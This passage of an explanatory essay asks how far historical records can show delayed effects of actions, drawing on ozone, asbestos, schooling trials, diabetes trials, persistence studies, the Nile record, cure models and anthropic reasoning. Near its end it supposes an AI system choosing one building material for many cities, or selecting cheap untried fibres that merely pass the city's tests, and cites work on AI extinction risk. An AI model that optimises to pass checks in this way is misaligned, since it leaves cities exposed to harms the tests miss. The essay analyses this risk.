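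Measurements of falling ozone did not show what caused the fall, and some scientists suspected changes in air circulation or the sun. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that areas with low ozone had high levels of reactive chlorine, which circulation alone would not produce.

A few countries, including the United States and Canada, restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s because of the prediction. The worldwide treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987, after the measurements at Halley. The commenter who debated with Kosoy used CFCs as an example of people avoiding disaster by thinking. That describes the first restrictions, but most countries acted only after someone had measured the damage.

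Ozone depletion will outlast most of the people who caused it. The UN World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies continue, while NASA projects the 2070s. Reimann (2026) calculates that leaks from factories that still use ozone-depleting gases as raw materials could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about 7 years.

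Single years are a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) describes the 2025 ozone hole as one of the smallest in recent decades, while NASA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The amount of long-lived gases can't have changed that much in a year, but the weather over Antarctica did. Someone who saw only those two years would have concluded that the ozone layer was deteriorating.

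The effects of CFCs have lasted for decades, which contradicts the fading claim. The CFC case also supports the present-state claim better than the other two cases do, because the chemicals that carry the effect forward can be measured. A forecaster who knows today's concentrations of chlorine and the gases that release it has little need for records of past refrigerator sales.

### Trials that researchers followed for decades

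Few randomised trials run long enough to provide much evidence about effects over decades. Some that do are trials of early schooling, and their results show a puzzling pattern.

The Perry Preschool study began in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the early 1960s with 123 children from poor Black families. Those who attended the preschool scored higher on IQ tests at first, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by about age 8. At age 40, 60% of the preschool group earned more than $20,000 a year, compared with 40% of the control group. By then, 36% of the preschool group had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the control group.

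The difference in arrests is only about 2.2 standard errors, and the researchers looked at many outcomes. They had also moved some children of working mothers into the control group after the original assignment. Statisticians who later corrected for both problems still found lasting benefits. Even so, 123 children at one preschool are a small basis for a claim about early education in general.

In the 1980s, Tennessee's Project STAR randomly assigned more than 11,000 pupils and their teachers to classes during the pupils' first four years of school. Raj Chetty and co-authors linked the pupils to tax records and reported in 2011 that those assigned to better classes, as judged by their classmates' test scores at the end of the year, earned more at age 27. The effect of a better class on test scores had faded in later grades, but its effect on traits such as effort and behaviour lasted. Pupils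 in small classes were more likely to go to college, but the researchers could not detect an effect on their earnings.

Anyone who looked only at eighth-grade test scores would therefore have concluded that the effects were over. The scores did not measure whatever carried the benefit into adult life, so the window claim fails for records made up of test scores. An index that uses early measurements as surrogates would have been wrong in the same way.

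Perry's gains returned after fading, but those of other programmes may not. Another Tennessee trial, of the state's pre-kindergarten programme, followed 2,990 children from low-income families. Those who got a place were ahead at the end of the programme, level with the others within about a year, and, in the latest results, behind them on state tests by the sixth grade. Nobody yet knows how they will do as adults.

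The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which began in 1977, shows both patterns. It assigned newly diagnosed patients to stricter or ordinary control of their blood sugar. It also assigned some patients with high blood pressure to stricter or ordinary blood pressure control. When the trial ended in 1997, patients returned to ordinary care, and the differences in blood sugar and blood pressure between the groups soon disappeared.

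Ten years after the trial, patients who had been under stricter blood sugar control with the main drugs were still having fewer heart attacks and had a 13% lower death rate. A 2024 analysis, with up to 24 years of follow-up after the trial, showed little sign of this benefit fading. Stricter blood pressure control had prevented strokes and other complications during the trial, but those benefits did not last once the difference in blood pressure was gone.

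The contrast is useful because both results come from one study, with the same doctors and the same death registers. A past difference in blood sugar went on affecting people whose current blood sugar was the same, whereas a past difference in blood pressure mostly stopped mattering. Over a decade, the claim that effects fade is therefore wrong about blood sugar treatment and roughly right about blood pressure treatment, and elapsed time doesn't explain the difference. Presumably, high blood sugar does early damage that the body can't repair, while much of the harm from high blood pressure depends on current pressure.

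### Claims about centuries

Economists have looked for effects that last much longer than a lifetime. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish authorities in Peru forced more than 200 Indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In a 2010 study, Melissa Dell used colonial lists of districts and modern surveys to compare households just inside the mita's old boundary with households just outside it.

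People living on either side of a boundary, close to it, should be much alike except for the boundary's effects. Dell studied a stretch of the mita boundary in the southern highlands where altitude and ethnic mix were similar on both sides. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25% less, and their children were about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth.

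She also proposed how the effect lasted. The authorities kept large private estates out of the mita districts because estates would have competed for workers. In her account, estate owners elsewhere had secure land and enough influence to get roads built. The mita districts ended up with fewer roads and more subsistence farming. If she is right, someone who knew today's roads and landholdings could forecast much of the difference without knowing about the mita. Her study would then be evidence against the fading claim but not against the present-state claim.

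During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them, while other towns with Jewish communities had no massacres. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2012 that the towns with massacres also had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party, more deportations and more anti-Jewish letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

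This finding is stranger than the one from Peru, because many of these towns had expelled their Jews and had none living there for centuries. Parents would have had to pass on hatred of people whom neither they nor their children had met. The finding also has a different meaning for an agent that wants to predict the effects of its actions, because Voigtländer and Voth treat the massacres as a sign of medieval antisemitism. The same attitudes could have caused both the massacre of 1349 and the attack of 1923, even if the massacre had no effect on the attack.

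### Why nearby places can mislead

Morgan Kelly, an economic historian, argued in 2019 that many such results look much stronger than they are. Neighbouring places resemble each other in soil, wealth, religion and much else, so a standard significance test that treats them as independent counts the same information several times.

Suppose a study covers 300 towns in 10 regions, and all 30 towns in each region are identical in both their medieval past and their modern politics. The study then has only 10 independent observations. If the analyst treats it as having 300, the standard error comes out too small by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). An effect that seems to be four standard errors from zero, which would be very strong evidence, is actually only about 0.7 standard errors from zero, which is almost no evidence.

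Real towns are not identical, so Kelly tested the problem by simulation. He took 27 published studies and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise, generated so that nearby places got similar values. In most of the studies, noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the real history could still appear to explain it, with high statistical significance. In a follow-up a year later, he added simple controls for broad geographical trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

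One reply is that the better studies compare places near each other instead of relying on broad regional patterns. Dell compared places on either side of a boundary, and Voigtländer and Voth checked their result by comparing towns with others close by. A smooth gradient from east to west can't easily explain why one town differs from the next. But Kelly found that studies with apparently careful designs did no better in his tests than simple comparisons. A long boundary may also provide fewer independent comparisons than it seems to, because places along the same stretch share a valley, a market and a road.

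Researchers have since turned to repairing the statistics. In 2024, Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed that two unrelated variables will tend to look strongly related if each drifts across a map the way a random walk drifts through time, however many places a researcher adds. They developed tests and corrections for this. Timothy Conley and Kelly followed in 2025 with a simpler procedure, which first removes the main geographical patterns and then groups the places into a few large clusters. Voth, whose own work was among the field's prominent findings, helped write software that lets other economists use Müller and Watson's methods.

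Kelly's criticism shows that the usual significance levels can't be trusted, so each claimed effect has to be defended separately. It doesn't show that history has no lasting effects. The case for Peru is stronger, because Dell identified a carrier that people can look for in land registers and on road maps. The case for Germany depends more on the statistical association.

The evidence for the three delayed harms is much less vulnerable to this problem. Herbst's patients did not come from neighbouring districts with a shared past. Wagner's did, but Newhouse found the same disease in London, and Selikoff found it among American insulation workers.

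### The Nile

The longest series in this area gives the Nile's lowest water level for each year. Officials took the measurements at the Roda gauge near Cairo, and the series is almost unbroken from 622 to 1284. In 1951, the British hydrologist Harold Edwin Hurst published a study of how large a reservoir would have to be to even out the river's good and bad years.

His method takes n years of river flow and subtracts the average. It adds up the surpluses and deficits year by year, then measures the range R between the highest and lowest running total. This is the storage needed to release the same amount of water every year. Dividing R by S, the standard deviation of the yearly flows, makes different rivers comparable. If each year is independent of the rest, then over long periods

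R / S ≈ c × n^H, with H = 0.5

where c is a constant. Hurst found that H was typically closer to 0.73, both for rivers and for other natural records such as tree rings. The difference adds up over time. When a record gets 100 times longer, R/S grows by a factor of 10 if H is 0.5, but by a factor of 29 if H is 0.73. A reservoir designed for independent years would be far too small, because dry years cluster into dry decades and dry decades into dry centuries.

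Benoit Mandelbrot and co-authors offered an explanation in the 1960s called long memory. In their model, the correlation between two years k years apart falls roughly as

ρ(k) ≈ H(2H − 1) × k^(2H − 2)

For H between 0.5 and 1, the correlation between years declines so slowly as the gap between them grows that the correlations over all gaps add up to infinity. No fixed window of past years contains everything useful for predicting the next year. The claim that effects fade holds only in a weak sense, because the correlation approaches zero but has no natural timescale for doing so.

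Estimates of H for the Roda minima are often around 0.85. At that value, the model gives a correlation of about 0.62 between one year and the next, 0.30 at ten years and 0.15 at a hundred. An ordinary short-memory process, in which each year depends only on the year before, could match the correlation of 0.62 between neighbouring years, but its correlation would be less than 0.01 at ten years and effectively zero at a hundred.

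A hydrologist with 30 years of data could hardly tell these two processes apart. She has only 20 pairs of years ten years apart, so her estimate of that correlation has a margin of error about as large as the difference she is looking for. She has no pairs a hundred years apart. She also has to measure each year against the average of her own 30 years, so if the whole period was unusually dry, her data won't show it.

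She would be overconfident about the average too. If years were independent, the standard error of a 100-year average would be one tenth of the standard deviation of single years. With H at 0.85, it is half, so a hundred years of data give about as precise an estimate of the river's true average as four independent years would.

A shift in a river's average level can produce correlations much like those from long memory, and even the longer record does not fully rule out this explanation. Suppose that a river's level varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, and that its average rises by 1 halfway through a 600-year record. This river has no memory, but an analyst who is unaware of the shift will find a correlation of about 0.12 between levels a hundred years apart, because most such pairs fall in the same half. That is close to the 0.15 from long memory. The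 Czech-born hydrologist Vít Klemeš argued in 1974 that shifts of this kind could account for Hurst's result.

The average can shift because the climate or the riverbed changes, or because someone alters the gauge. A new gauge was built at Roda around 715. Statisticians later found that the variability of the recorded levels changed at about that date, so part of the pattern in the early figures may come from the gauge. It may not explain all of the pattern, since H stays well above 0.5 in analyses of the later centuries alone.

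How a forecaster should use old data depends on which explanation is right. Under long memory, a drought in the year 900 still helps a little in predicting the level in 1200, but if the average shifted in 1100, it doesn't help at all. Ryabko's point that nobody can verify a mixing assumption against a general alternative matters in practice here, because 663 years of measurements haven't settled the question. The Nile record refutes the assumption that dependence on the past fades quickly in nature, but it can't show how long the effects of human actions last because it doesn't contain any.

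### What carries an effect forward

The cases differ widely in how much of their delay is secure.

| Case | Delay or duration | Likely carrier | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 30 to over 50 years | Fibres in the body | Whether the risk ever levels off |
| DES | 15 to 20 years, perhaps over 40 | Altered tissue | Risk after middle age |
| CFCs | Decades, probably past 2060 | Long-lived gases | Date of recovery |
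| Blood sugar control | Up to 24 years after the trial | Damage to blood vessels | How the damage persists |
| Early schooling | 20 to 35 years | Habits and behaviour | Mixed results across programmes |
| Peru's mita | About 190 years | Land ownership and roads | Few independent comparisons |
| German antisemitism | Almost 600 years | Attitudes passed on in families | Geography, and the unexplained gap |
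| The Nile | Centuries | Unknown | Long memory or shifting averages |

The findings at the top are the most secure because, in each case, researchers identified something that physically lasted and confirmed the link with more than one kind of evidence. Identifying what carried the effect matters more than the length of the delay. For example, a claim about an effect over 190 years that is supported by a road map is easier to check than a claim about 40 years with no known link between cause and effect.

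None of these cases contradicts the present-state claim, because of the carriers. They do refute the fading claim as a general rule for any period up to several decades. But researchers tend to study and publish effects that lasted, so this list can't show what fraction of actions have late effects. The blood pressure results show that some effects do stop when their cause stops.

Given these carriers, the building agent can ask on the day of approval what will still be there on day 31. A paint that has evaporated by then is a smaller worry than a fibre that the lung cannot dissolve. This applies the dissipation argument to one material at a time, and the agent could answer the question with a laboratory test instead of waiting 30 years.

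Asking what remains of a substance would have worked well for asbestos and CFCs, which people bought for their durability, but badly for DES. A pharmacologist could have correctly said that none of the drug remained after a few weeks, but it had caused a lasting change in a tissue that nobody had thought to examine. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* similarly acknowledges that some hazards in its case studies had costly consequences that nobody could have foreseen at the time.

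## How far an incomplete record can change the odds

A plausible short-range prior is that delayed effects are rare within some class of actions, such as approving a building board. One well-established case, such as asbestos, refutes only the stronger claim that no action has delayed effects, which few people would defend. Someone who thinks that 1 board in 100 has a delayed effect already expects a few cases like asbestos, so the asbestos deaths alone can't show that she is wrong. To test her claim, the city has to count the boards that caused no trouble as well as the ones that did.

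### Sixty clean files

Suppose the city finds files on 60 boards that it approved long ago, and no file mentions a delayed effect. If boards of this class never have delayed effects, this result was certain. If 5% of them do, and the files would have recorded every case, the probability of this result is 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 22 to 1 in favour of no delayed effects, and an agent that started at even odds should now be 96% sure that boards of this class never have them.

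But the files may miss delayed effects, because people move house and doctors seldom ask about the materials in their patients' walls. Suppose that when a board has a delayed effect, its file mentions it only 30% of the time. Under the 5% hypothesis, each file then has a 1.5% chance of mentioning one, and the probability of 60 clean files rises to 0.985^60, or about 0.40. The ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1, which takes the agent from even odds to 71%. The city would need about 204 files of this quality to match 60 complete ones. If every delay is longer than the period the files cover, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many files there are.

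With r for the rate of delayed effects, d for the share of them that the files catch, and n for the number of clean files, the calculation is:

likelihood ratio in favour of "none" = 1 / (1 − r × d)^n

| Rate that "none" competes with | Files catch every effect | Files catch 30% | Delay exceeds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 650,000 to 1 | 41 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5% | 22 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
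| 1% | 1.8 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Sixty files with no recorded delayed effects are good evidence against a rate of 20%, even if such files record only 30% of these effects, but they are almost no evidence against a rate of 1%. How much this matters depends on the decision. The cheap board that might cost 3 units more later was worth buying if the chance of that cost was below a third, and these 60 incomplete files would be enough evidence to make that choice. A city worried about a fatal disease would care a great deal about a rate of 1%.

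### Priors that no record can move

Updating multiplies the prior odds, so an agent that starts with odds of zero stays there. The old register of 2,000 residents favoured the harmful world by about 80,000 to 1. For an agent that started at a million to one against harm, it would move the odds to about 12 to 1 against. A second, independent register like it would bring them to more than 6,000 to 1 in favour. An agent that had ruled out harm completely would have to attribute even a thousand such registers to coincidence or clerical errors. A designer can rule out delayed harm by accident, for example by giving an agent only hypotheses in which each month's results depend solely on that month's actions.

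A prior can also be so flexible that no record can count for or against it. The present-state claim has this problem if its defenders can add hidden states without limit, because one of those states could be a complete copy of the past, and the claim would then fit every possible record. The claim becomes testable when someone specifies what the state consists of. If they say that a person's age and lung scan are enough, the city can compare people of the same age with the same scans and see whether those who once lived with the board fall ill more often.

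### Follow-up that stops too soon

Selection effects are distortions that arise when some cases are more likely than others to enter the record. An agent can allow for them by changing the likelihoods, as with the 30% figure. The simplest arises when people stop watching before the slowest effects appear.

Medical statisticians have this problem when they estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. Someone who is well after five years may be cured, or may relapse in year six. In the standard model, the share of patients who have not relapsed by time t is

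S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

where p is the share who never will, and S₀(t) is the share of the others who have not relapsed yet. For the boards, p would be the share that never cause a delayed harm. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, build on a result from the 1990s by the statisticians Maller and Zhou. It states that the data can identify p only if the longest follow-up is at least as long as the longest delay. With shorter follow-up, slow cases look like cured ones, and the estimate of p is often too high.

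Suppose 5% of boards are harmful, half of those have shown their harm by year 30, and harms appear slowly at first and faster later on. (The table uses S₀(t) = 2^−(t/30)³.)

| Years of follow-up | Harmful boards already detected | Boards that look harmless | Likelihood ratio for "none" over 5%, from 60 clean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 19% | 99.1% | 1.7 to 1 |
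| 30 | 50% | 97.5% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 96% | 95.2% | 19 to 1 |

A plot of the share of unaffected boards over the first ten years would be almost flat. In medicine, people often take a long flat stretch as a sign that no more cases will come. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging this by eye is often ambiguous and leads people to overestimate the share of patients who are cured.

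Silva-Resende and colleagues propose a formal test and a way to calculate how much longer to watch. The test compares the share of patients still unaffected at the end of the study with the long-run share that a fitted curve predicts. If the observed share is clearly higher, some cases are probably still to come. The analyst then chooses a tolerance and uses the curve to find the required time. One earlier definition of cure in cancer research required that fewer than 10% of the patients who would eventually die of the disease were still alive. With that 10% tolerance, the city would need to follow its boards for about 45 years, or about 56 with a tolerance of 1%.

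This calculation extrapolates from a curve fitted to the cases seen so far, so it assumes that later cases will follow the same pattern. When there are no cases, as in the sixty clean files, the analyst has no curve to fit and must estimate the likely delay from other evidence, such as experience with other fibres. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) uses a more relaxed standard, which requires only that the chance of an event after the study ends be very small. Its test assumes that the frequency of new cases does not rise late in the record. A 20-year record of mesothelioma would violate this assumption, because the risk is still rising steeply at 20 years.

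### Striking findings and missing files

People are more likely to publish a surprising harm than an uneventful outcome. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past actions had a delayed effect, and researchers wrote up 80% of these but only 5% of the other 980. The published record would contain 16 reports of delayed effects and 49 reports of no delayed effect. A reader who assumed this record was representative would estimate the rate at about 25%, when the true rate is 2%.

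She could correct the estimate if she knew that a delayed effect was 16 times as likely to be written up. Dividing the library's odds of 16 to 49 by 16 gives the true odds of 1 to 49, a rate of 2%. But she will rarely know the factor to divide by. If it could be anything from 4 to 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 7.5%.

Unequal publication matters less for the universal claim, because one real delayed effect refutes it no matter how the case came to be published. But a false alarm could seem to refute it too. If researchers tested 1,000 harmless actions and each test had a 1 in 20 chance of a spurious finding, they would get about 50 false findings of delayed harm. Asbestos is a secure case because separate records in South Africa, London and the United States agreed.

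Missing files usually make harm look rarer than it is. If a flood destroys files at random, the city has fewer cases but no new bias. Bias arises when files on harmful boards are more likely to disappear, perhaps because lawsuits bankrupt the manufacturer and nobody keeps its papers. Suppose 60% of the files on harmless boards survive, but only 10% of those on harmful ones. Sixty clean files then favour the hypothesis that no boards are harmful over the hypothesis that 5% are by only 1.7 to 1, even if every surviving file is complete.

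### Records that nobody could have kept

In the most extreme case, the event destroys everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look. They argue that the absence of such an impact from the geological record therefore doesn't show that its probability is negligible.

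Their simplest model has a single period in which a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that people are still here, the probability that it happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who look back therefore find a catastrophe in only 1 period out of 11 on average, although the real chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high as the one they would infer. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly cause human extinction.

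In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because it ignores that survival is itself evidence. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and find traces of one eruption. They know that Q is 0.1 and want to compare an eruption rate of 1 in 2 with 1 in 11.

The chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.0014 at the higher rate and 0.39 at the lower rate, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a single eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Combining the two ratios gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would give exactly the same odds, with no extinction involved.

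The match is exact because the probability of seeing k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor doesn't contain P, so it cancels in any comparison between two values of P. Ćirković and colleagues give a formula of the same form when they extend their model to a series of disasters. For a fixed number of observed disasters, its value is highest when the rate of disasters equals the observed frequency, as Thomas's argument requires.

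Thomas suggests that the argument for a bias seems convincing because it resembles fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with this net learns little about how many small fish are in the pond. But if she knows the net was designed to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Thomas also imagines a Martian studying the Earth's geology. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption and a person on Earth could not, but both find none, and Thomas argues that they should reach the same conclusion about the risk.

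An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar case with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Surviving is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, so keeping it for a second round is safer than switching. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about 1 time in 1,000.

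Thomas's argument relies on the disputed assumption that people should match their confidence to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Someone could instead apply this rule before she knows which person she is. Learning who she is would then favour worlds with fewer people, by 10 to 1 if one world has 10 people and the other has 100, so her final confidence would no longer match the chance. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on such an unusual starting point. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the bias appears only if there are very many inhabited planets and people treat themselves as random members of a narrow group, the observers at the same point in their planet's history. A commenter who defended the bias in reply to the post has since withdrawn that defence.

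If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is evidence about the size of natural risks. Our species' 200,000 years of survival then favour a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one. This calculation excludes risks that people create, many of which did not exist for most of that time.

Ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem for the city. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher would have found some centenarians even if the diet were bad for them. The result would mean more if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100. Similarly, an inspector who surveys century-old houses will see only walls that have lasted. To learn whether the building method was safe, she should start with the permits from 100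 years ago and find out what happened to every house.

### When acting on a rate changes it

Even an accurate rate can stop applying once someone bases a policy on it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this happens to the statistical relations economists use to advise governments. These relations come from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so it can also change the relation the government was relying on.

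His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. A baker who sees the price of bread rise can't immediately tell whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. She bakes more in case it is only bread. Output therefore rises when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above trend = c × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose c is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. In the records, output is 1% above trend in years when inflation reaches 4%. A government that read those records might decide to hold inflation at 4% permanently. Once bakers expected 4%, output would return to trend, but inflation would still be 4%.

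The economists' estimate was correct for the period they studied. Lucas pointed out that a model can forecast the next few quarters very well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy. He thought economists could sometimes predict how the relation would change. If the government announces a clear rule and people understand it, past data on how they behaved under different rules may show how they will respond. But he thought it would be difficult, or perhaps impossible, to accurately assess a tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962, because it was so new that nobody could tell what rule businesses believed the government was following. Keynesian economists later questioned whether changes in expectations explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, so the size of the effect has to be measured in each case.

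A new approval policy in the city won't change the damage that a given dose of fibre does to the lungs, but it might change the dose. Suppose 20% of boards used to crumble, and worried landlords promptly replaced nine tenths of those, so only 2% of all boards stayed on the wall in a dangerous condition. If the boards are the same but landlords trust the building agent's approval so much that they stop checking, and replace only four tenths of the crumbling ones, that share rises to 12%. An agent that took the old rate of disease from the records would then underestimate the harm about sixfold.

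### Transfer by resemblance and by mechanism

The simplest way to apply a record to something new is to find a class it belongs to and use the rate for that class. For example, 6 of the 200 earlier boards caused serious problems later, which gives a new board a 3% chance of doing so. But a new board belongs to many classes. Suppose 10 of the 200 boards contained fibres, and 5 of the 6 that caused problems were among them. The chance would then be 50% for a board with fibres and about 0.5% for any other. The records alone can't show whether a board made from an unfamiliar fibre belongs with the 10 or with the 190.

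Knowing how the old fibres caused harm can show whether their record applies to the new one. They did their damage by staying in the lung, so a laboratory could test how quickly the new fibre dissolves. If it dissolves within a fortnight, the 50% rate no longer applies, however much the board looks like the old ones. If it lasts for decades, the city has reason to worry, even if the manufacturer sells it as a plastic and the files record no harmful plastics.

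However, a mechanism covers only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of, so this approach would have missed the harm from DES. The past rate is useful because it includes harms that nobody foresaw. Suppose half of the 3% came through routes that the city now knows how to test for, and the tests catch 90% of those cases. A board that passes every test still has about a 1.7% chance of serious later costs, mostly from routes that nobody is testing. Better tests for known harms would hardly lower that chance. So the city can use mechanisms to adjust the part of the risk it understands, and estimate the rest from how often earlier boards caused unexpected problems after people thought they had checked everything.

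### Actions without precedent

An action can be new to people and still have a natural counterpart. Before physicists built the most powerful particle colliders, some people worried that a collision might create a different state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Hut and Rees replied that cosmic rays had already struck the Earth and the Moon many times with far more energy than any collider could reach in the near future, and both are still here after about 4.5 billion years.

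Ćirković and colleagues object that the Earth's survival is worthless as evidence here, because nobody would be alive to record its destruction. Thomas's reasoning treats survival as good evidence. The disagreement makes little practical difference in this case. Tegmark and Bostrom had devised a method that uses the late date at which the Earth formed instead of its survival. At 95% confidence, their method puts the typical time before such a natural catastrophe at more than 2.5 billion years, and Thomas's calculation, which includes survival as evidence, puts it at more than 4.5 billion.

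Some actions that only an AI system could take have no counterpart in the historical record, although parts of them may. Suppose a single system chooses the building board for 100 cities, and some boards contain a fibre that causes lung disease. Past cases show what the fibre does to one person's lungs, but not what happens when one system chooses for every city. If each city chose independently and each board had a 5% chance of being harmful, an average of 5 cities would have a harmful board, and the chance of all 100 having one would be practically zero. If the system chose the same board everywhere, the average would still be 5, but there would be a 5% chance that all 100 had a harmful board. Old records of separate decisions can be used to estimate the 5%, but they contain no case of every city making the same mistake together. The disease would also be harder to notice, because there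 would be no city without the board for comparison.

An AI system might also choose from options that people never considered. Suppose it searches millions of possible fibres for the cheapest one that passes the city's tests, and the tests catch 90% of harmful fibres. If 3% of the candidates are harmful, as with ordinary boards, about 0.3% of those that pass are harmful. But cheap, untried fibres might be harmful far more often. If half of them are, about 9% of those that pass are harmful, even though the tests still catch 90% of harmful fibres. The 3% rate came from boards that human manufacturers chose for their own reasons, so it may not apply to fibres the AI selects.

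A model can substitute for missing precedents only if the harm could occur in it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) identifies properties a model needs to be informative about one argument for the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. A simulation of robots stacking blocks, for example, contains nobody who could die, so it would show no deaths whether the hypothesis was true or false. That result is not reassuring, because its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of a file that closes before the disease appears.

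### What would settle the matter for a class of actions

For a familiar class such as insulating boards, the city could settle the matter if officials had listed every board at the time of approval. A list compiled later would favour the boards that people remember. Someone would also have to follow every board for longer than the longest plausible delay, or know what share of delayed effects the follow-up misses.

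The city could estimate that share by testing its archive on harms it already knows about. If other evidence has shown 40 boards to be harmful, and a search finds signs of trouble in the files of 12, then searching the archive catches about 30% of delayed effects, with a margin of error from about 18% to 45%. Sixty clean files would then favour "none" over a 5% rate by between 1.7 and 3.9 to 1. Even these ratios may be too high, because known harms are probably easier to find.

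The number of boards needed depends on how rare a harm the city wants to rule out. If n complete files record no harm, the rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Sixty files can therefore rule out rates above 5%, but ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 complete files, or 10,000 that record only 30% of delayed effects. The list could also show that delayed effects are more common than the agent assumed. If 4 of the 60 boards had one and the follow-up was complete, the evidence would favour a rate of 5% over 1% by about 62 to 1.

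The rate would apply to a new board only if the board could cause harm in the same ways as those on the list and people would inspect and repair it as they did the old ones. Laboratory tests can help show how the board might cause harm, but the city would have to check whether landlords keep inspecting their walls after the agent takes over approvals.

When an action has no precedent, the city has to create the record as it goes. It could allow the new board in a few randomly chosen buildings, leave similar buildings without it, and follow the residents of both for decades. It could stop the programme if early scans showed fibres accumulating in people's lungs. If even the first use would affect everyone and nobody could undo it, no trial is possible, and the case for going ahead has to rest on known mechanisms and on how often such reasoning has missed something before.
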